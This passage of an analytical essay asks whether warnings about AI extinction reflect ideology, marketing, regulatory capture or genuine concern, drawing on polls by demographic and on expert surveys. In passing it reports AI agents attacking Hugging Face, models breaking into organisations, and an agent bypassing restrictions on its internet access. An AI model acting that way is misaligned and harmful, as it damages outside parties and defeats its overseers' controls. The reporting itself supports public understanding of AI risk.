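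Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas behind the drive for AGI descend from Anglo-American eugenics, that racism, sexism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Some of the history is well established. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society, and in 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s. But the origins of these ideas don't show that such attitudes are widespread among people who work on AI today. Showing that would take a survey of those people.

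Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a hostile response to Gebru, objects that she describes men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as men obsessed with building it. The objection is fair for Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, but much less fair for the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who feared AGI and set out to build it. Longtermism can make that choice look like a duty. If a well-made superintelligence would secure a vast future and a badly made one would destroy it, a person who trusts himself more than his rivals has a reason to build it first.

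The astrophysicist Adam Becker makes a similar argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025), treating space colonies, digital immortality and the fear of rogue AI as parts of one faith in technological salvation. But that faith can't fully explain the fear, because Marc Andreessen and other accelerationists share much of the hope for a technological paradise yet dismiss the danger, while Hinton and Bengio became afraid after long careers outside these movements. Ideology can explain how many younger researchers first encountered the argument that AI is dangerous, and why some of them went to work for the companies they feared.

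### Warnings as advertising

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who dread all-powerful AI and people who long for it are alike, since both tell the public that such a machine is coming. A company that calls its program a possible threat to civilisation is also telling customers that the program is capable. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, more rudely calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

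The best evidence that people can benefit from voicing worry comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He offers this as an example of how one company can improve the others, but it also shows that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire in a market where good researchers are scarce and very expensive.

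But advertising can't easily explain every warning. Companies that wanted to boast would choose dangers that flatter them, such as a model too clever to control. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations after staff set up tests wrongly flatters no one. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence, because OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police. Amodei also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before he had his own company to promote.

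### Rules that favour incumbents

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new airline into the main routes. With AI, the worry is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $10 million audit is trivial for a company with revenue of $50 billion but would take a fifth of a start-up's revenue of $50 million.

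It also matters who does the auditing. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and has suggested METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* replies that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs could overpower humanity by sheer numbers. Anyone can check the steps of that argument, but outsiders would find it harder to check METR's independence.

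In September 2026, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told Amodei and Altman that their two companies were the frontier, so if they were frightened they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they did nothing until they got the regulation they wanted, he said, he would conclude that they had been seeking regulatory capture all along. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post.

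This test is less decisive than it sounds. Two companies might each prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but lose customers by slowing alone. An executive who sincerely worried about catastrophe would ask for a rule that binds both companies, and so would one who only wanted less competition. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances after the Baptists and the bootleggers, who both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Andreessen has applied the idea to AI, with the sincere worriers as the Baptists.

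The specific rules AI companies ask for are better evidence of their motives than the fact that they ask for rules. Townhall notes that Amodei's September essay leaves out product liability, which would make companies pay for the damage their systems do and would cost the largest ones most. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to go beyond rules for a few frontier companies by protecting personal data and encouraging competition. An executive who backed such laws would be harder to accuse of seeking regulatory capture.

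### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon be automated and advance faster than anyone could understand or control it, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the number later passed 1,300.

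Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a tally from that evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Signing the statement carried little risk, especially at Anthropic, where Amodei had signed and the company endorsed it. Most employees at each of the three companies did not sign, and they may have disagreed, preferred to stay quiet or not seen it in time. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers, so their financial interests overlap with their bosses'.

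The letter is evidence that neither donor influence nor a single ideology fully explains the warnings. The signatories work for rival companies with different backers. They include Dean Ball of OpenAI, who previously worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and a colleague of his who looks forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". A wish for favourable rules fits better, because the companies would gain from government help with a problem that antitrust law makes awkward for them to solve together.

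Employees and executives don't always want the same thing. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes nearly a thousand staff who urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating for military work. The signatories were asking their companies to give up money, which makes their letter better evidence of conviction, though it was about surveillance and weapons rather than extinction.

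### A resignation two months early

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest after six, so he gave up his shares by leaving. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, and his accusation could lower their value.

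Townhall's column on capture points to donors. It says that Coxon took a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, and that the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs Tallinn's giving. If this is right, donors may have helped Coxon come across the argument and find an audience. But Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic, and paying someone to denounce it just before it sold shares to the public would have worked against their financial interests. Fame is a more plausible reward, since the post drew more than 100 million views.

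In the post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit to greater fear in private. If so, they are understating their fear in public, the opposite of what an advertiser would do. This is one man's report of private conversations, but a colleague who stayed has partly supported it. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent unless there is regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

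Hubinger's decision to stay is harder to interpret than Coxon's decision to leave. He may think he can do more good inside the company, and he is presumably well paid there. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe nobody else would act responsibly, so they must get there first. Both a sincere longtermist and someone looking for a reason to keep his job would give that explanation.

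Coxon is not the first to take such a risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Two cases among thousands of employees don't show what moves the rest, and a sacrifice is evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. For example, a retired New York transport worker spent about $140,000 of his savings on posters warning that the Last Judgement would come on 21 May 2011, as the preacher Harold Camping had predicted.

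### Executives who call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

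Over the same period, Anthropic went from trailing OpenAI in 2023 to, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), winning the race and preparing to go public by September 2026. A slowdown tends to keep companies in their current order, so the leader has the most reason to want one. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Because the technology and the company's interests changed together, the timing of his change of mind can't show which of them caused it.

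Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei did not delay the share sale. He also doubts the evaluators, because Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year and he thinks anyone who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will soon apply for one.

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators, and he proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Those limits would constrain Anthropic as well as its rivals, so they fit the marketing explanation poorly, but they would slow anyone trying to catch up, too. Amodei also wrote that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its principles. That claim would be more useful as evidence if outside accounts supported it.

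OpenAI slowed down alone for a while. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported a further pause in September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

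A company earns nothing from a product it shelves, so these decisions are more convincing than any open letter. They also support Sacks by undermining the claim that no company can slow down by itself, although the pauses lasted weeks and OpenAI went on selling its existing models. But Sacks suggested a motive unrelated to extinction. A company may face enormous lawsuits if its software attacks strangers, and customers don't want a program that ignores its instructions. OpenAI could have made all these decisions for those reasons, even if nobody there believed that AI might kill everyone.

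### What people say about their own reasons

Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers mostly cover how likely they think various outcomes are, and reveal little about how they reached those views. The employees who signed the July letter did give reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear reaction. His colleague Geoff Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder to find. A Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes wrote that his profession can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

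These reasons are about machines, and they come from people who work on them every day. But nobody would add to a public letter that his friends all think the same or that the subject makes his job feel important. People may not even know that such things influence them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked.

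The same doubt applies to critics who say their own concern for present harms comes purely from the evidence. A better study would ask people how dangerous they think AI is before they apply for a grant or job in the field, and ask them again some years later, whether or not their applications succeeded. If only the successful applicants grew more worried, the cause could be money, colleagues or what they saw at work. If both groups grew more worried by about the same amount, the critics would need an explanation other than pay.

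## Public worry about AI extinction by gender, race and income

Most people who fear AI have no shares, grants or reputation that depend on it, so polls of the general public can test the charge in a way that studies of the AI industry can't. If a comfortable life makes people fear superintelligence, the rich should fear it more than the poor, men more than women, and white people more than everyone else. Crawford wrote on behalf of people who already face bias, and pollsters have now asked some of them what they worry about.

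### Who is very concerned

The most detailed figures come from a YouGov (2026) online poll of 1,099 adult US citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April. Its last question was how concerned respondents were about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race". The table gives the answers in per cent.

| Group | People | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat | Not very or not at all | Not sure |
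|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 533 | 16 | 29 | 45 | 40 | 16 |
| Women | 565 | 20 | 26 | 46 | 35 | 20 |
| White | 722 | 14 | 29 | 43 | 41 | 16 |
| Black | 141 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Hispanic | 156 | 27 | 20 | 47 | 28 | 26 |
| Family income under $50,000 | 410 | 22 | 27 | 49 | 32 | 20 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 305 | 14 | 30 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Over $100,000 | 254 | 15 | 28 | 43 | 46 | 11 |
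| No degree | 711 | 20 | 26 | 46 | 32 | 22 |
| College degree | 387 | 14 | 29 | 43 | 48 | 10 |

Black and Hispanic respondents were nearly twice as likely as white respondents to be very concerned. People on low incomes were also more likely to be very concerned than those on middle or high incomes. If we include people who were somewhat concerned, the share ranges only from 43 to 49 per cent across the groups. Men, white people, the rich and graduates were not the more worried group on either measure.

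Part of the difference doesn't show in the last column. People without a degree were unsure twice as often as graduates, and poorer people were unsure more often than richer ones. Among those who gave an opinion, about 60 per cent of people with family incomes under $50,000 were concerned, against 48 per cent of those with incomes over $100,000. These figures are better if "not sure" means "I haven't thought about it", and the table's are better if it means "not especially concerned".

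### Which gaps are larger than chance

Only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic people answered the question, and a different 141 people would have given somewhat different answers. For a share *p* among *n* people chosen at random, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error for 25 per cent of 141 people is about 7 points. But when YouGov has too few respondents of some type, it counts each of them as more than one person, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. A standard approximation divides *n* by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, which YouGov gives as 0.809, so the divisor is about 1.65. The 141 Black respondents therefore provide about as much information as 85 people chosen at random, and the margin grows to 9 points. The true share of Black Americans who are very concerned could plausibly be from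 16 to 34 per cent.

The margin of error for the gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The margin is 3.3 points for white respondents and 9.2 for Black respondents, so the margin for the gap between them is 9.8 points.

| Gap in the share who are very concerned | Size in points | Margin of error | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic over white | 13 | 9.5 | Yes |
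| Black over white | 11 | 9.8 | Just |
| Income under $50,000 over $50,000 to $100,000 | 8 | 7.2 | Just |
| Income under $50,000 over more than $100,000 | 7 | 7.6 | No |
| No degree over college degree | 6 | 5.8 | Just, and rounding could reverse it |
| Women over men | 4 | 5.8 | No |

Four of the six gaps are larger than their margins of error, and all six lean the same way. If the groups didn't really differ, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one gap that large about a quarter of the time. But these comparisons aren't independent. Black and Hispanic Americans are poorer on average than white Americans, so the income gap and the race gaps may be partly the same gap. In the "very or somewhat" column, no gap comes close to its margin. The largest, between the lowest and highest incomes, is 6 points, with a margin of 10.

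The arithmetic assumes random selection, but YouGov draws its respondents from people who volunteered for its panel. In 2024 Pew Research Center described an experiment in which it had asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no American is, but 12 per cent of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24 per cent of those who gave their ethnicity as Hispanic. Some people click through surveys for the payment, and some lie about who they are. YouGov's panel may have far fewer such people than the one Pew tested, but careless clicking could still inflate the share of Hispanic respondents who chose "very concerned", which accounts for the largest gap in the table.

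The poll gives fairly good evidence that privileged Americans are no more afraid of extinction by AI than other Americans. It gives weaker evidence that Black, Hispanic and poorer people are more likely to be very afraid.

Other surveys have found similar patterns. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, asked Americans in October 2025 about 16 worries concerning AI. Demographic traits explained only 8 per cent of the variation in how worried people were, and the only two notable predictors were being a woman and spirituality. The Washington Stand reports Pew figures in which 68 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men said that AI was moving too fast. A Fox News poll in April 2026 found that 54 per cent of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, while 60 per cent of women without a college degree had an unfavourable one. None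 of these three results is about extinction alone, but affluent people, if their attitude to AI is unusual, seem to like it more than others do.

### Bias and extinction in the same poll

The same poll provides a test of Crawford's claim that present harms matter more than superintelligence to people who already face bias. An earlier question listed 15 possible results of AI, including "the reinforcement of societal biases" and the replacement of human jobs. YouGov asked each person about ten of them, chosen at random. The table compares the percentages who were very concerned.

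| Group | Bias | Job losses | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 33 | 42 | 16 |
| Women | 41 | 48 | 20 |
| White | 37 | 43 | 14 |
| Black | 34 | Too few people | 25 |
| Hispanic | 40 | 58 | 27 |
| Income under $50,000 | 36 | 50 | 22 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 35 | 40 | 14 |
| Over $100,000 | 40 | 41 | 15 |

In every group, more people were very concerned about bias than about extinction, so Crawford was right about the people she wrote on behalf of. But the gap was wider among white and affluent respondents. White respondents were more than two and a half times as likely to be very concerned about bias as about extinction, and the ratio was about the same for people with incomes over $100,000. Among Black respondents, 34 per cent were very concerned about bias and 25 per cent about extinction. Only 103 Black respondents saw the bias question, which gives that answer a margin of error of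 about 12 points, so it would be rash to conclude that Black Americans rank the two dangers more evenly. The poll does count against the idea that white and affluent members of the public overlook bias in favour of extinction.

The question's academic wording, "the reinforcement of societal biases", may have affected the answers. Among people without a degree, 23 per cent were not sure how concerned they were about it, compared with 11 per cent of graduates. A question about police arresting the wrong man because of a computer match might have produced a larger gap between Black and white respondents.

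### The white male effect

People who study how the public judges danger would not have expected white men to be the most worried about AI extinction. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of about 1,500 Americans who rated hazards such as nuclear waste and chemical pollution. White men rated the hazards as less risky than white women, non-white men and non-white women did. Much of the difference came from the roughly 30 per cent of white men who thought the risks were very low. Those men were richer, better educated and more conservative than everyone else, and they trusted institutions and authorities more. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less danger in the world because they control and benefit from so much of it. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues, including the same three researchers, found the pattern again in a new national survey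 and called it the white male effect.

Dan Kahan and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2007, after surveying about 1,800 Americans. They argued that people resist evidence of a danger when accepting it would lower their group's standing. White men who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were especially sceptical about the risks of guns and pollution, where their way of life was under attack. White men with other outlooks had views much closer to those of the rest of the population. On this account, sex and race affect how people see risks mostly through the values and roles that go with them.

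If AI is like other hazards, white men should be the people least worried that it will kill everyone. YouGov reported its results by sex and by race separately, so they don't show how worried white men were. But men were less worried than women, and white people were less worried than people of other races, as the theory predicts.

Crawford's suggestion can be read as a claim that superintelligence is an exception to the usual pattern. Affluent white men may be calm about nuclear waste because they are in charge, and a machine cleverer than they are would end that. This hypothesis is coherent, but the reversal it predicts hasn't appeared among the general public. A national poll of 1,099 adults can't rule out a reversal among a few thousand engineers or a few dozen billionaires, because it will include almost none of them.

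People who have worked in the technology industry are closer to the group Crawford had in mind. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 people in February and March 2026, those who had worked in the industry were about as likely as respondents overall to be concerned that some technology would end the human race (43 per cent compared with 41 per cent), though the question was about technology in general.

Familiarity with AI makes a bigger difference. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey in which 36 per cent of all respondents were concerned, compared with 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Matthews's suggestion that the fear spreads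 among people who work with computers fits these figures better than Crawford's does. A simpler explanation also fits: people become concerned when they see what the software can do. Some people presumably read about AI because it already worried them.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about AI extinction again in September and October 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38 per cent of them very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

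The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The newspaper says that concern ran across political, gender and age groups, but it gives figures only for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Seventy per cent of Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Blaze Media asked Politico about gender and class for its article *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), but had no reply by its deadline.

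A poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post is the most reliable of these, because Ipsos recruits its panel by random sampling instead of taking volunteers. Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. According to ABC's report, reprinted by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The figure was 40 per cent among Democrats, 34 among independents and 24 among Republicans. The report mentions income only for other dangers. Majorities in every income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and similar majorities in every group expected it to increase inequality.

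Concern about extinction among Americans now differs more clearly by politics than by wealth or sex, which is a recent change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives. Surveys of more general worries about AI in 2025 found no such division either. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025, and Clearer Thinking found that October that political views made no significant difference to overall concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53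 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in late September 2026.

Kahan's theory can account for this. Conservatives had no reason to resist warnings about AI while the issue wasn't partisan. Then the argument turned to regulating a successful industry and slowing a race against China, and Trump called the warnings a hoax. The same shift would follow if voters took their opinions from the politicians they like, and we can't tell from the polls which explanation is right. Either way, the people most worried about extinction in 2026 are on the side of politics that also worries most about discrimination. In YouGov's survey of February and March, 70 per cent of Democrats and 44 per cent of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on discrimination.

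Nearly all of this polling is American. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows that concern was also rising in Britain in September 2026, though AI's impact is a much broader subject than extinction. Polls of two rich English-speaking countries can't show what people in Nigeria or Indonesia think.

### What people mean by concern

Polls have found that between about a quarter and three quarters of Americans are worried, and much of the spread is due to differences in the questions. The lowest figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June, described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

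| Poll, 2026 | What people judged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May and June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Ipsos, October | The risk of extinction is high | 33% |
| YouGov, March and April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Public First, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

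Answers to the questions about concern depend on both how likely people think extinction is and how much they mind the prospect. A mother who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand may be very concerned because her children would die in it, while a man of 90 who puts it at one in ten may not be concerned at all. Quinnipiac's question also sets a low bar, since nearly anything could potentially threaten human survival.

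The figures are much lower for everyday worry. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults in April and estimated that 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, although 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years.

Some of the answers are also hard to take literally. If 17 per cent of American adults, some 45 million people, really thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, it would show in how they vote and save. Many probably chose the strongest answer available to express dislike of AI or distrust of the people who make it.

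Voters' priorities suggest the same. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2 per cent who both thought it likely and ranked AI in their top two. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore barely more likely than others to rank AI that high, at about one in 14 compared with one in 18. Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) similarly found that 3 per cent chose AI as their first or second issue, while 46 per cent chose the cost of living.

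Both polls came before the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, and voters may care more now. Jain thinks the danger will seem theoretical to most people until they see its effects in their own lives.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, shows how these worries can coexist. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he says his chief concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brings up *The Terminator*, a film about machines that kill people, and says he can't control where AI will end up. A pollster could truthfully count him as worried about extinction, but he puts his job first, as Crawford would have expected.

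### The critics' reply

The low ranking of AI in polls supports the critics better than the answers to questions about concern do. Few critics have claimed that only rich white men would tell a pollster they were worried, but they can say that the AI safety field differs from the public in ranking catastrophe above poverty, policing and work. Only 1 per cent of the voters in Puck's poll made AI of any kind their first issue, so the field's ranking is unusual. The polls don't show whether the few members of the public who share that ranking are richer or whiter than the rest, and 1 per cent of a normal sample would give a pollster only 10 or 20 people to study.

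The critics also object to who sets the agenda, a complaint Cremer and Kemp made from inside the field. Polls about extinction don't measure this, because the pollster chooses the subject. A cleaner in Houston who is asked whether AI might end the human race might have preferred a question about the software that sets her shifts.

The poll answers also don't provide an independent check on the experts. Politico's poll took place in the week after Coxon resigned, and the people who said they saw a risk had very likely heard about it from the same small group of people warning about it. The growth in concern among liberals since 2023 may reflect better evidence or better publicity. A public majority that learned of the danger from the news is almost no evidence of how large the danger is.

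Most people have not simply taken the industry's word for it. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 per cent must have held both views. In Politico's poll, about half thought that the AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Much of the public worries despite distrusting AI leaders, which is a problem for critics who hoped that exposing the warners' interests would make people discount the warning. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, which many people on both sides of the dispute have also asked for.

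## Concern among experts outside Western technology circles

Critics of the fear of AI catastrophe usually name people in North America or Britain, and most of the polling covers Americans. If the fear were specific to those places, experts who trained or work elsewhere should share it less, but surveys of AI researchers and statements by leading Chinese scientists suggest otherwise. Evidence from Africa, India and Latin America is much thinner, and some scholars from those regions think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from their own concerns.

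### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

The Berkeley group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it invited everyone it could reach who had published the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people worried about catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people responded, about 15 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most versions of the question also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs.

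When asked directly about extinction or such a loss of power, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median answer of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had studied in Europe or North America. These medians may exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. If 51 of 100 researchers say 5 per cent and 49 say 10, the median is 5, but it becomes 10 if two people change their minds. On a more general question about the long-run effects of AI, the median chance given to extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent among both people educated in Asia and those educated in North America, and the Asian group was more hopeful about extremely good outcomes. So researchers educated in Asia seem to be at least as worried about extinction as the others, but probably not twice as worried.

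Many people who studied in Beijing or Delhi now work in California, so these figures are better evidence of where researchers grew up than of the circles they move in. Grace and colleagues' forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task come from 624 people who studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and only 72 anywhere else, too few to show what researchers in Africa and Latin America think.

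The figures by gender give critics some support. Women, who made up about one in ten of the researchers, generally expected less extreme outcomes than men. Among the American public, by contrast, women are slightly more likely than men to be very concerned about extinction. But the men in the survey also put more weight on extremely good outcomes, and a fear of losing their place at the top would explain only the greater weight they put on extremely bad ones.

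AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the results | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or permanent loss of power | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
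| Gave at least a 10% chance, all three versions of the question | About 47% | 51% |
| Would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly | 35% | 34% |
| Want more research on AI safety | 70% | 72% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only two points. Portfolio gives no figures by region or gender for the later survey. It reports that the researchers who ran the survey think staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. That makes the survey more useful for testing the charge, since most respondents probably had no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

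Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. He has a point, because the wording clearly affected the answers. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a median estimate of 5 per cent from researchers asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. It gives a median of 10 per cent from another group, who were asked how likely AI was to do so because people could not control it. The second estimate should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way the outcome could happen.

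Wording can't explain all of the concern, though. On the general question, which let researchers divide 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 38 per cent of them gave the worst outcome at least 10 per cent. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while AI experts put it at 3 per cent. All these numbers are rough guesses, so the surveys are better evidence of who is worried than of how large the danger is.

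Surveys also show that most researchers rank other problems higher. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 43 per cent thought so about a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were badly set. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A researcher can consistently put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still name a different main concern, since she may think that other people will deal with the risk or that nobody can.

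AI researchers' support for slowing development may have grown since the 2024 survey, in which about a third preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The 2024 question was about AI as a whole, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

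Saeri and colleagues assembled a panel in late 2025 whose members came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Saeri and colleagues found that these experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if efforts to reduce the risks continued as usual. Most of the 37 countries could still have had only one member each on the panel, and the institutions that IDM names are nearly all American, British or Australian.

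### Chinese scientists and their government

The best-known warnings from outside the West have come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that have each ended with a statement. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, started them in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

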